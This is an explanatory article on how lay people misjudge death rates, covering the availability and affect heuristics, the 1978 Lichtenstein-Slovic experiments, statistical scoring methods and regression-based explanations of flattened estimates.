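# Availability, the affect heuristic and lay misjudgment of lethal risks

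## What availability and affect mean, and how risk judgments are scored

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers, including how often lay people (those without professional training in the subject) think accidents, diseases, crimes and disasters kill. In the 1970s psychologists began comparing these beliefs with official death statistics and found large errors. Two explanations have dominated since. The first is the availability heuristic, in which people think a kind of death is more common if it comes to mind more easily. The second is the affect heuristic, in which people judge danger by their feelings and so think the things they dislike are dangerous. In the 2000s writers on the risks of artificial intelligence used both ideas to explain why the public neglects catastrophes that have never happened.

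### Two heuristics

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the example that people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. This rule usually works, because distant things look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. Anyone who knows the rule can predict which way the errors will go, so claims about heuristics can be tested.

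In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman defined the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability "by the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". A year later they gave the example of a person who assesses the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. This rule is sensible most of the time, since people generally recall examples of common things faster than examples of rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. In one of the 1973 experiments, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners, 80 wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

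The definition and the heart-attack example describe slightly different mental acts. Under the definition, a person only has to sense how easy recall would be, without recalling anything, much as one can tell that a puzzle is hard before trying to solve it. The person thinking about heart attacks actually retrieves cases and presumably notices how many there are. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) pointed out in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that the original wording fits both mechanisms, and they defined each separately. Ease of retrieval is the felt or expected effort of bringing examples to mind, whatever their number. In availability by recall, people estimate how common a cause of death is from the number of victims they can recall in their social circle (family, friends and acquaintances).

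The 1973 experiments could not show whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall, because ease and number rose and fell together. When Tversky and Kahneman gave volunteers seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or four-legged animals they could name in two minutes, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers they then named. The famous names were easier to recall, and listeners also recalled more of them (12.3 of 19 on average, against 8.4 of the 20 others). With lethal risks, ease and number can lead to different judgments. Someone might have lost three relatives to stroke and never met anybody hurt by a tornado, yet immediately picture a flattened town when thinking of tornadoes. That person would judge stroke more common by counting remembered cases, but might well choose tornadoes if they went by ease.

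The affect heuristic, which came later than availability, is judging the risks and benefits of something from an overall good or bad feeling about it. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, use "affect" for a quality of goodness or badness that a person attaches to a thing, whether or not the person is aware of the feeling. On their account, people's mental images of objects and events carry positive and negative tags, and someone making a judgment consults all of these tags, which together they call the "affect pool". This takes less effort than weighing pros and cons or searching memory for examples.

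If a single feeling drives judgments of both risk and benefit, as the affect heuristic holds, people will think the technologies they like are safe and useful and the ones they dislike are dangerous and useless. Across many technologies, judged risk should then fall as judged benefit rises, a pattern called the inverse relation, which availability does not predict. Slovic and colleagues argue that this pattern must arise in people's minds, because actual risk and benefit tend to rise together if they are related at all, since society would probably ban a very dangerous activity that brought little good. The two heuristics are much harder to tell apart when people judge only death rates, because murder, for example, is both easy to remember and horrible to think about. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) wrote in *How Do People Judge Risks* that nobody had yet systematically tested the two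 accounts against each other.

### Four ways to misjudge a risk

Saying that people misjudge risks can mean at least four different things, and a study that establishes one may provide no evidence about the others.

The simplest misjudgment of risk is a wrong death count. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the best-known study of the subject, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students how many Americans die each year of various causes. For botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, one group's typical answer was 379, while the true figure was about two.

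Ranking causes of death in the wrong order is a different error. In another experiment in the same paper, most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many. Someone can rank every cause correctly and still put every count ten times too high. It is also possible to get the order wrong with nearly correct counts. Leukemia killed about 7,100 of every 100 million Americans a year and accidental falls about 8,500, so a person who guessed 8,000 for leukemia and 7,900 for falls would have the order wrong but neither number far off. Judging ratios falls between ranking and counting. Nearly all the students knew that car accidents kill more people than diabetes, but their typical answer was 356 times as many, when the right answer was 1.4.

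People's estimates of national deaths don't show how much danger they think they are in themselves. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants, "We do not mean more likely for you", and asked about a person picked at random from the American population. A healthy 20-year-old student may know that heart disease is the country's leading killer and also believe, correctly, that it is very unlikely to kill her next year. Another may greatly overestimate national deaths by drowning but feel safe because she never goes near water.

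Worry out of proportion to harm is the hardest of the four to score. In *Rating the Risks*, experts and several lay groups rated the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths closely, while the lay ratings did so only moderately. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Part of the gap came from beliefs about disasters rather than ordinary years. When the researchers asked how many people would die in an exceptionally bad year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power. A government safety study from the period had put the worst credible reactor accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Lay ratings also tracked how much dread a hazard inspired, and a person who minds some deaths more than others is not necessarily mistaken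 about any fact.

Because these judgments differ, researchers comparing explanations have to say which judgment they measured. Pachur and colleagues measured judged frequency, perceived risk, and the value of a statistical life, which is how much money it is worth to prevent one death from a given cause.

### How researchers score the answers

Causes of death differ so much in frequency that ordinary graphs and averages work poorly. The list in the 1978 study ranged from botulism, which killed about one in every 100 million Americans a year, to all diseases together, which killed 849,000 per 100 million. On a ruler where all diseases take up a metre, homicide would sit about one centimetre from the zero end, and botulism about a thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal ratios equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10,000 to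 100,000. It also means that a guess of 20 for a cause that kills two people and a guess of 200,000 for one that kills 20,000 count as equally large errors, although the first is too high by 18 deaths and the second by 180,000.

The geometric mean suits such a scale. It is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. Suppose three people guess 10, 100 and 100,000. The ordinary mean is 33,370, almost entirely because of the third guess, while the geometric mean is about 464. Lichtenstein and colleagues used the geometric mean to keep a few extreme answers from swamping the rest. It also gives opposite ratios equal weight. If one person thinks fireworks kill five times as many people as measles and another thinks measles kills five times as many as fireworks, the researcher enters 5 and 1/5. The geometric mean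 is 1, indicating a tie, whereas the ordinary mean is 2.6 in favour of fireworks.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). It does not measure accuracy, since a person who doubles every true death rate gets a correlation of 1 with every answer wrong. In the 1978 study, the logarithms of the group estimates correlated with those of the true figures at about 0.9, but the researchers warned against being impressed by this. The true figures spanned a range of more than 800,000 to one, so just knowing that botulism is rare and cancer is common would produce most of that correlation.

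To look at particular causes, researchers plot people's estimates against the true figures and fit a line, or sometimes a curve, that passes as close as possible to all the points. This line shows what people typically estimate for a cause of a given frequency. A residual is the vertical distance from one point to the line, so it shows how far people's estimate for one cause departs from their usual estimate for causes about as common. Readers easily confuse this with the distance from the true figure. For example, one group of students gave a typical estimate of 86,537 deaths a year for all accidents taken together. That was below the true figure of 112,750 but nearly seven times what the fitted curve predicted, because the students guessed far lower for other causes that common. All accidents therefore have a large positive residual, even though the students underestimated the death toll.

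Residuals help separate random error from systematic error. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time has random error, and averaging many readings removes most of it. Averaging doesn't correct systematic error, like that of a scale that always reads two kilograms heavy. If lay errors about death were random, one group's residuals would be a poor guide to another's. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared students with members of the League of Women Voters and found that the two groups' residuals correlated at 0.90. This is strong evidence of a shared pattern but much weaker evidence about its source, since two groups in the same town may read the same newspaper, know similar people, or share a way of handling uncertain knowledge. A regular pattern can even come from noise. In one mechanism that Hertwig and colleagues considered, unreliable processing pulls roughly accurate knowledge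 toward the middle of the range.

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In an urn problem from Tversky and Kahneman, an urn holds either two-thirds red balls and one-third white, or the opposite. Someone draws five balls, putting each one back, and gets four red and one white. The chance of any particular sequence with those counts is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3), or 16/243, if the urn is mostly red, and (1/3)⁴ × (2/3), or 2/243, if it is mostly white. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of the mostly red urn. Putting the white urn first gives 1/8, since a value below 1 favours the hypothesis named second. Multiplying the odds a person held beforehand by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should hold afterwards, so somebody who began by thinking the mostly white urn four times as likely should end at two to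 one for red. A factor close to 1 means that the data barely distinguish the hypotheses, but it does not show that an effect is absent.

A direct replication repeats a study with new participants while keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, for example by giving a new sample of students the same pairs of causes of death with the same instructions. Many reruns are looser. Slovic and colleagues recount that when Slovic and Tversky returned to some earlier gambling experiments, they made three changes, including removing all losses from the gambles and adding a rating of attractiveness. If a looser rerun succeeds, it shows that the finding holds beyond its original setting, but if it fails, it leaves open whether the original result was a fluke or the changes caused the failure. Even a perfect direct replication confirms only the result and not the explanation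 given for it.

### From misjudged deaths to neglected catastrophes

The argument from these studies to unprecedented risks has four steps: people misjudge death rates, their errors are systematic, vividness or publicity causes the errors, and the same process makes people neglect dangers that have never occurred. Popular accounts move through these steps quickly. Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, goes straight from the misjudged death rates of the 1978 study to the "obvious hypothesis" that people talk more about murders than about suicides. But each step needs its own evidence, because a later one can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

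Comparing people's estimates with good statistics is enough to show that they misjudge death rates. Showing that the errors are systematic requires agreement between separate groups, and preferably replications. Showing what causes them requires more evidence, because many things could produce the same pattern of errors. Hertwig and colleagues observed that neither the 1978 researchers nor those who followed had tested specific predictions of the availability heuristic; they had mostly used it to explain their results afterwards. The link between availability and these errors remains in dispute. Pachur (2024) reanalyzed existing data in *The perception of dramatic risks* and, according to the Technical University of Munich (2024), Pachur's university, found that deaths among people one knows influenced judgments far more than media coverage did.

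Applying the death-rate studies to dangers that have never occurred requires the largest extrapolation, partly because "misjudge" changes meaning. Those studies concern counts and rankings, whereas neglect concerns worry and action, and an unprecedented event has no death rate to check answers against. Tversky and Kahneman discussed such events at the end of their 1973 paper, but only as a proposal; all ten of their experiments had countable answers. They suggested that when past cases seem irrelevant, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event, and think the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had observed that people living on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about.

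That fits the neglect of unprecedented risks well, but the same pages contain an example that points the other way. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many people must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film that vividly portrayed one. The film was enough to make such a war available to them, even though none had ever happened.

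## The 1978 study of judged death rates

When Lichtenstein, Slovic and their three co-authors planned their experiments, most evidence suggested that people were good at judging frequencies. Laboratory volunteers who watched a series of lights, letters or numbers could usually say quite accurately how often each one had appeared. A member of the team later recalled in Scientific American that they had expected lay estimates of death tolls to be generally accurate too. But the frequencies of causes of death could easily be harder to judge, because people learn about most deaths second-hand and some causes are thousands of times as common as others. An earlier doctoral thesis had looked at accidents and crimes, but with only five participants.

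Lichtenstein and colleagues ran five experiments. People judged frequencies in four of them, and for the other, Experiment 4, the researchers gathered newspaper reports and ratings of personal experience that might explain the errors.

### Comparing pairs of causes

For Experiment 1, the researchers listed 41 causes of death, leaving out obscure ones and any whose toll varied widely from year to year. They took the true rates from government health statistics for 1968 to 1973 and made 106 pairs from the list. The more common cause in each pair killed from about 1.25 to about 100,000 times as many people as the other. For each pair, participants marked the more likely cause, then wrote how many times more likely it was. The answer sheet had a scale from 1 to 1,000,000, so participants could see that very large answers were acceptable.

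The participants were 111 students in Eugene, Oregon, and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in town. On average the students chose the right cause 71.3 percent of the time and the League members 76.8 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. People generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other. They made many errors on closer pairs, and on some they did far worse than chance.

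Stroke killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members judged stroke to be the more common cause of death. The students' typical answer was that accidents were 25 times as common as stroke. Suicide was 30 percent more common than homicide, but only 32 percent of the students and 30 percent of the League members judged it to be more common. The students' typical answer was that homicide was about five times as common as suicide, and the League members' was about seven times. If people had been guessing, about half would have been right, so these results suggest that many people shared false beliefs.

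People were also sure of some of these beliefs. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described a follow-up in which participants gave the odds that each of their choices was correct. Thirty percent gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99 percent of the time, but they were right 73 percent.

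Participants found the ratios much harder than the choices. The median student's answers were off by a factor of 22.5 in either direction, and the median League member's by a factor of 17.6. The logarithms of each group's typical judged ratios and the true ratios correlated at 0.69 for the students and 0.75 for the League members. Even so, the students gave typical ratios of between 100 and 500 for some pairs whose true ratio was as small as 1.5 and for others whose true ratio was as large as 100,000.

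Being well informed helped less than one might expect. The League members chose correctly more often than the students on 80 of the 106 pairs, but their estimated ratios were closer to the true ones on only 62, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

The students' answers were often wrong, but they were highly consistent with one another. In their typical answers, all accidents were 26.3 times as common a cause of death as stroke, and stroke was 10.5 times as common as emphysema, a lung disease. Multiplying these ratios gives 276, close to the students' typical answer of 269 when they compared accidents with emphysema directly. Stroke actually caused more deaths than accidents, so the students were using a wrong scale consistently. The 106 pairs contained 18 such sets of three causes, and the median participant put 17 of them in a consistent order, so the consistency wasn't just a product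 of averaging many people's answers.

### Primary and secondary bias

Lichtenstein and colleagues divided the errors into two parts, and the comparison of stroke with botulism shows both. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' typical answer was 106 times. The line the researchers fitted to all the students' answers predicts an answer of 1,002 for a true ratio of that size. The drop from 102,000 to 1,002 reflects a general tendency to understate large ratios, which they called primary bias. The further drop to 106 is specific to this pair, and they called such departures from the line secondary bias.

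Primary bias shows up in the slope of the fitted line. For the League members, the line is

judged ratio = 2.03 × (true ratio)^0.70.

If the exponent were 1, judged ratios would grow in proportion to true ones. With an exponent of 0.70, a tenfold increase in the true ratio raises the typical answer only about fivefold. The line gives a judged ratio of about 10 for a true ratio of 10, about 256 for a true ratio of 1,000 and about 6,400 for a true ratio of 100,000.

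Secondary bias is deviation from this line, so the researchers measured it with residuals. The true ratio of deaths from car accidents to deaths from diabetes is 1.42, for which the League members' line predicts an answer of about 2.6. Their actual answer was 99.6, or 38 times as high. For stroke and all accidents, the line predicts about 3.1, but they answered 0.13, about one twenty-fourth of that. The correlation of 0.90 between the two groups' residuals covers the 101 pairs that did not involve smallpox. Pairs with smallpox had no true ratio because the disease had killed nobody in the United States since 1949.

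### Words and occupations

Experiment 2 tested whether these errors were specific to causes of death. A group of 111 students judged which word in each of 100 pairs appears more often in ordinary English writing, and another 118 students judged which occupation in each of 95 pairs employs more Americans. The instructions were similar to those for causes of death. The true ratio within a pair went up to 6,126 for words ("the" against "cork") and 1,229 for occupations (registered nurses against lay midwives).

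People judged ratios considerably better for words and occupations than for causes of death. Judged and true ratios correlated at 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, and the fitted lines were steeper than for causes of death. For a true ratio of 1,000, the lines give a typical answer of about 2,400 for words and 390 for occupations, compared with only about 70 when students judged causes of death. People tended to exaggerate word ratios of every size. They understated occupation ratios only when the true ratio was around 1,000, but understated ratios for causes of death when the true ratio was above about 50.

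This rules out one simple explanation of primary bias, that people don't like writing large numbers, because the students readily wrote large numbers when judging words. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from experience, because people see far more words in a day than they see people at work, and they encounter even fewer deaths.

The first pair in each task may have distorted this comparison. In earlier experiments on how people estimate magnitudes, the first item had influenced all the later answers. The causes-of-death task began with tornadoes and polio, for which the students gave a typical ratio of 4.3, while the first pairs in the word and occupation tasks got typical ratios of 116 and 265. People who started with a large answer may have kept giving large answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, but they could not separate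 the effect of the first pair from the effect of the subject matter because everyone doing a given task saw the pairs in the same order.

### Estimating the number of deaths

Students who think accidents are 25 times as common as stroke may be overestimating accidents, underestimating stroke, or both. To find out which causes people misjudged, the researchers asked 74 new participants in Experiment 3 how many Americans died of each cause in a year.

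Everyone received one roughly correct figure as a standard. Forty people, the car-death group, learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The other 34, the electrocution group, learned that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated deaths from the remaining 40 causes and could change their answers until the whole set looked right. The researchers discarded the answers of three people whose estimates totaled more than 50 million deaths and one who put nearly every cause below 100.

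The table gives some of the results from Lichtenstein and colleagues. The columns headed "Times the curve" show each typical estimate divided by the value on the group's fitted curve for an equally common cause. A value of 2 means the estimate was twice as high as usual for such a cause, and 0.5 means it was half as high.

| Cause of death | True deaths a year | Car-death group's estimate | Times the curve | Electrocution group's estimate | Times the curve |
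|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 | 88 | 1.96 |
| Smallpox vaccination | 8 | 38 | 0.17 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 | 463 | 2.86 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 | 64 | 0.37 |
| Pregnancy, childbirth and abortion | 451 | 1,932 | 2.98 | 935 | 2.78 |
| Infectious hepatitis | 677 | 907 | 1.19 | 328 | 0.80 |
| Tuberculosis | 3,690 | 966 | 0.59 | 448 | 0.43 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 | 3,691 | 1.30 |
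| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.42 | 3,280 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 | 1,019 | 0.22 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | 50,000 (the standard) | 6.34 | 33,884 | 5.76 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.77 | 91,285 | 9.32 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 | 4,737 | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 | 21,503 | 0.51 |

Primary bias is visible from top to bottom. Both groups gave estimates that were too high for the rarest causes and too low for the commonest ones. For the car-death group, the fitted curve is

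log(estimate) = 0.07 × (log true deaths)² + 0.03 × log true deaths + 2.27,

with logarithms to base 10. It gives about 410 for a cause that kills 100 people, 3,200 for one that kills 10,000 and 93,000 for one that kills a million. A 10,000-fold difference in actual deaths thus becomes a difference of about 230-fold in people's estimates. Because the true figures covered such an enormous range, their logarithms still correlated with those of the estimates at 0.89 for the car-death group and 0.91 for the electrocution group.

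The choice of standard considerably affected the estimates. Although both standards were close to the official figures, the car-death group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. This group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate more common ones, while the electrocution group switched from overestimation to underestimation at about 250. For infectious hepatitis, which killed 677 people and so falls between these points, the car-death group's estimate was too high and the electrocution group's was too low. Whether people overestimate a moderately rare cause therefore depends partly on what number they have just heard.

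People's ranking of the causes was much more stable. The logarithms of the two groups' estimates correlated at 0.98. Ratios calculated from these estimates also correlated at 0.94 and 0.93 with the ratios that the students in Experiment 1 had given directly. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) later asked how likely various conditions were to kill the people who had them. They put the question in four mathematically equivalent ways and got similar rankings but enormously different numbers. The rankings in these studies are therefore better evidence of what people believe than the estimated death counts are.

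Secondary bias was also stable across the two groups, whose residuals correlated at 0.91 over 40 causes. Tornadoes and lightning killed nearly the same number of people, but the car-death group estimated that tornadoes killed more than five times as many as lightning, and the electrocution group estimated more than seven times as many. Both groups also thought homicide killed more than three times as many people as diabetes, but diabetes killed about twice as many.

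The researchers had told the car-death group approximately how many people die in motor vehicle accidents, yet that cause had one of the group's highest residuals because the curve gives only about 7,900 deaths for a cause that common. Homicide, cancer and the "all accidents" category also had high residuals in both groups, although both groups underestimated them. Smallpox vaccination had a very low residual, although both groups overestimated its death toll.

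### Warning people about their errors

If vividness and publicity mislead people, then warning people about vividness and publicity might help. Experiment 5 tried this twice, concentrating on secondary bias.

In the first attempt, 30 students compared 31 of the original pairs after reading why earlier participants had gone wrong. They were told that people judge by how easily they can imagine a death, how many victims they have known, how much publicity the cause gets and whether anything makes it stand out, and were asked not to let such things bias their answers. Another 22 students compared the same pairs without this warning. The warned students were the most accurate on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12, and the original participants from Experiment 1 on 9. On the pairs where the warned students did best, the improvement was usually small. For example, diabetes killed 95 times as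 many people as syphilis, and the typical estimate of this ratio rose from 2.4 to 9.7.

The second attempt gave people more help. The researchers chose 19 pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, showed new participants the earlier answers, told them these were badly wrong and asked for better ones. All participants worked through three examples with the correct answers. The 29 people in the warned group also read about the supposed sources of error, with a suggested explanation for each example; the 27 in the control group did not. On average, 53.8 percent of the warned group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier answer, compared with 52.4 percent of the control group's. Both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even people who knew that an answer was badly wrong could not consistently tell which way to change it.

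This result is compatible with the availability heuristic, because people who know that publicity has distorted their impressions may still have no other information to go on. But the warnings would also have failed if they had named the wrong causes of error. Their failure therefore supports neither side, although success would have been some evidence for the researchers' explanation.

One of the worked examples also shows how easy it is to find an explanation for an error after seeing it. Earlier students had thought leukemia killed more people than accidental falls. The researchers told the warned group that this might be because leukemia was dramatic and got more publicity, or because falls are common but usually not fatal. But their own half-year count of deaths reported in the local newspaper included 15 from falls and only one from leukemia. The newspaper may be a poor measure of what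 students saw and heard, but the count doesn't support the publicity explanation.

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that changing the task might work better than warnings. In an earlier experiment they cited, people who had to produce examples of a category before estimating its size showed somewhat less bias. They also suggested breaking a hard question into easier ones. To estimate road deaths, for example, a person could estimate the population, the number of car trips each person takes and the chance of dying on a trip, and then multiply. For primary bias, they thought it might be best to correct people's estimates statistically, using the fitted equations to work back to more accurate figures.

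### Explanations of primary bias

The researchers considered several explanations for why people's estimates varied too little. They rejected the idea that people were reluctant to use extreme numbers because of the results with words and occupations. They also considered whether averaging could have produced the pattern. If most people give a large ratio in the right direction and a few give a ratio in the wrong direction, the typical answer moves toward 1 even if nobody understates the ratio. But large ratios came out too small even when almost nobody had the direction wrong. All the League members and 99 percent of the students knew that heart disease killed more people than smallpox vaccination did. The true ratio was 90,000, and the typical answers were 12,244 and 3,610.

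Lichtenstein and colleagues thought anchoring was a more promising explanation. Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little, so answers end up too close to the starting point. They saw the clearest sign of it in Experiment 3, where the group given the higher standard gave higher estimates. The different opening pairs in Experiments 1 and 2 also fit anchoring.

The standards seem to have influenced people, but they cannot be the whole explanation. If people had started from 50,000 car deaths and adjusted too little, their estimates should have stayed too close to 50,000. But the car-death group estimated 2,138 deaths from diabetes, when the true figure was 38,950. For stroke, the true figure was above 50,000 and the estimate was far below it. People could still have been anchoring on some other number, such as a vague idea of a typical death toll, but nobody measured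 that number.

The availability heuristic is another possible explanation. Lichtenstein and colleagues cited a memory experiment in which people who recalled any words from a category recalled about the same number whether the category was large or small. If memory for deaths works the same way, and people base their estimates on how many examples they recall, they will give similar estimates for causes that differ greatly in frequency. Hertwig and colleagues pointed out that this would require people to recall roughly as many deaths from measles as from diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues took that assumption from the word experiment and did not ask their participants to recall deaths. Later researchers proposed that flat estimates can also arise for purely statistical reasons, without any bias in memory.

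### Explanations of secondary bias

Secondary bias matters more for the argument about vivid dangers, because it concerns why people judge tornadoes to be so much deadlier than lightning when the two kill about equally often. Lichtenstein and colleagues offered several explanations without choosing among them.

Publicity was one of these explanations. Newspapers report some deaths much more than others, so people may accurately remember what they have read and still misjudge how common each cause of death is. The researchers found that the local paper favoured violent deaths and, for example, reported homicide far more often than suicide.

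They also suggested that young people have seen an unrepresentative sample of deaths. Students know few people who have died of stroke, stomach cancer or diabetes, which all had low residuals. They are more likely to hear of deaths related to car accidents or pregnancy, which had high residuals. Hertwig and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that gives this some support. It found that the 1978 judgments reflected how often people of the participants' own age die of each cause. But youth alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the League members made nearly the same errors as the students and were hardly any better at comparing stroke with accidents. The League members were probably older on average, although the 1978 researchers did not report their ages.

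Another explanation was that people confuse how deadly a condition is with how many people it kills. Suppose a rare disease kills half of the 10 people who catch it each year, while a common one kills one in 10,000 of the 10 million who catch it. The rare disease is far deadlier to catch, but it kills five people a year and the common one kills 1,000. Something like this confusion may have happened with smallpox. Only 26 percent of the students realised that smallpox vaccination killed more Americans than smallpox itself. The disease is terrible and the vaccine is very safe, but many Americans were receiving the vaccine and none were catching the disease.

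The researchers tested this explanation and found little support for it. They had 31 other students rate how likely each condition was to kill someone who had it. If people were mistaking deadliness for frequency, causes with high ratings should have had high residuals. The correlations between the ratings and the residuals in Experiment 3 were only 0.04 and 0.08. Confusion about deadliness may still explain a few cases, such as smallpox vaccination and asthma, but not the general pattern.

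Vividness became the best-known explanation. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the causes with the highest residuals (botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, motor vehicle accidents, all accidents and cancer) as "all sensational events". Most of those with low residuals, including asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease, seemed to them "undramatic, quiet killers". They thought people find sensational deaths easier to bring to mind and so judge them more common, as the availability heuristic would predict.

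The researchers drew this contrast from looking at two graphs. They had not rated the causes for drama beforehand and, as Pachur pointed out, did not test statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. (When Pachur did so decades later, the difference appeared in the 1978 data but not in two newer data sets.) Some causes also fit the contrast badly. Lightning is surely dramatic, yet the researchers had listed it among the causes that both groups relatively underestimated, and they left it out of their list of quiet killers. They classed cancer as a whole as sensational but stomach cancer as quiet. It is unclear whether anyone would have sorted the causes this way without seeing the results.

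Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledged that their 1978 results disagreed with laboratory work about as often as they agreed with it. In earlier experiments with word lists, people had judged concrete words, which are easier to picture, to be less frequent than equally common abstract ones, and had given lower estimates for words whose repetitions came close together. By analogy, people should underestimate deaths that are easy to picture or that come many at a time, as in floods and tornadoes. The 1978 study found the opposite. The researchers suggested that people may pay extra attention to disasters because disasters are emotional in a way that repeated words are not.

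None of the five experiments varied how easily people could bring a cause of death to mind, so they could not show that availability caused the errors. The researchers varied only the standard in Experiment 3 and the warnings in Experiment 5. Two years later, Slovic and colleagues summarised the study more boldly in *Facts vs. Fears*, describing the overestimated causes as "dramatic and sensational", in keeping with availability. They dropped the qualification that many of these causes were overestimated only relative to the fitted curve, and did not mention that participants had put the number of homicides at less than half the true figure.

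Lichtenstein and colleagues were more tentative about dangers that lack good statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal and the then-new technique of recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms). They suspected that the same biases affect judgments of these dangers and may even be stronger. The biases they named included overestimating rare events, so their suspicion gives no general reason to expect people to neglect a danger because it is rare.

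## Regression and shrinkage as explanations of flattened estimates

A sensible person with imperfect information would overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, even if vividness and publicity had no effect. Primary bias alone therefore doesn't show that something distorts people's picture of death. Suppose someone has a vague impression that appendicitis kills 50,000 Americans a year. Few causes kill that many, so her impression is more likely to be too high than too low, and she should write down a smaller number. If she treats every impression this way, her estimates will bunch together in the middle.

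Psychologists raised this kind of objection at once. James Shanteau, who had commented on drafts of the 1978 paper, published alongside it a short commentary whose title asked when a response error becomes a judgmental bias. Two explanations of the flattening have since developed, which are easy to confuse but make different predictions. The first is shrinkage, in which people deliberately or automatically move uncertain estimates toward the average. The second is regression toward the mean, in which random error in the estimates makes them look flattened.

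### Why good estimates are too flat

Let *t* be the logarithm (to base 10) of the number of people a cause of death kills. Across all causes, *t* has a mean *m* and a variance *A*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Nobody knows *t* exactly. Each person has some evidence about it, equal to *t* plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of *B*. A simple rule for turning evidence into an estimate is

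estimate = *m* + *w* × (evidence − *m*).

A person who sets *w* at 1 takes the evidence at face value, and one who sets it at 0 ignores it and gives the same answer for every cause. The expected squared error of this rule is (1 − *w*)²*A* + *w*²*B*. Shrinking more, by lowering *w*, increases the first term because it removes real differences between causes, but it reduces the second because it lets less noise through. The sum is smallest when *w* = *A*/(*A* + *B*), so a person should shrink more when the evidence is noisier.

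Suppose the mean is 3, which corresponds to 1,000 deaths, and the noise varies as much as the true values do, so *A* = *B* and *w* = ½. A cause that kills 10 people has a *t* of 1, so its average estimate is 3 + ½ × (1 − 3) = 2, or 100 deaths. A cause that kills 100,000 has a *t* of 5 and an average estimate of 4, or 10,000 deaths. The person's estimates are ten times too high for the rare cause and ten times too low for the common one, but shrinking them toward the mean halves the expected squared error.

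If the person writes down the evidence without shrinking it, some answers for causes that kill 100,000 people will be too high and others too low, but they will average 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, answers for causes that kill 10 people will average 10. A plot of these answers against the true figures will show no flattening, however noisy the answers are.

Flattening appears only when a researcher swaps the plot's axes and averages the true death tolls of the causes for which this person answered 100,000. An answer that high usually contains some upward noise, so the true tolls average only 10,000. Anyone who saw only this second plot would conclude that people overestimate common causes and underestimate rare ones, the opposite of primary bias.

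The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Fiedler argued in a 2004 manuscript that regression toward the mean could produce primary bias without any systematic error. Hertwig and colleagues set out the proof in an appendix. It assumes that the true values and the estimates have the same variance and an imperfect correlation, *ρ*. Causes one unit above average on either measure are then, on average, only *ρ* units above average on the other, so the plot looks flattened whichever measure is on the horizontal axis.

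The assumption of equal variance matters a great deal here. Noise added to an accurate impression makes answers more spread out than the truth, so if the two spreads match, something must also have compressed the answers. With *A* = *B*, the three ways of answering give these slopes:

| How the person answers | Slope of answers plotted against truth | Slope of truth plotted against answers |
|---|---|---|
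| Reports the evidence without shrinking it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compresses answers until they vary as much as the truth | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shrinks by the best amount | 0.5 | 1 |

In every row, the two slopes multiply to 0.5, the squared correlation between answers and truth. The product equals the squared correlation in any data set, so dividing the squared correlation by the ordinary slope gives the reverse slope (truth against answers). Readers can therefore check a study that reports only a correlation and the ordinary slope.

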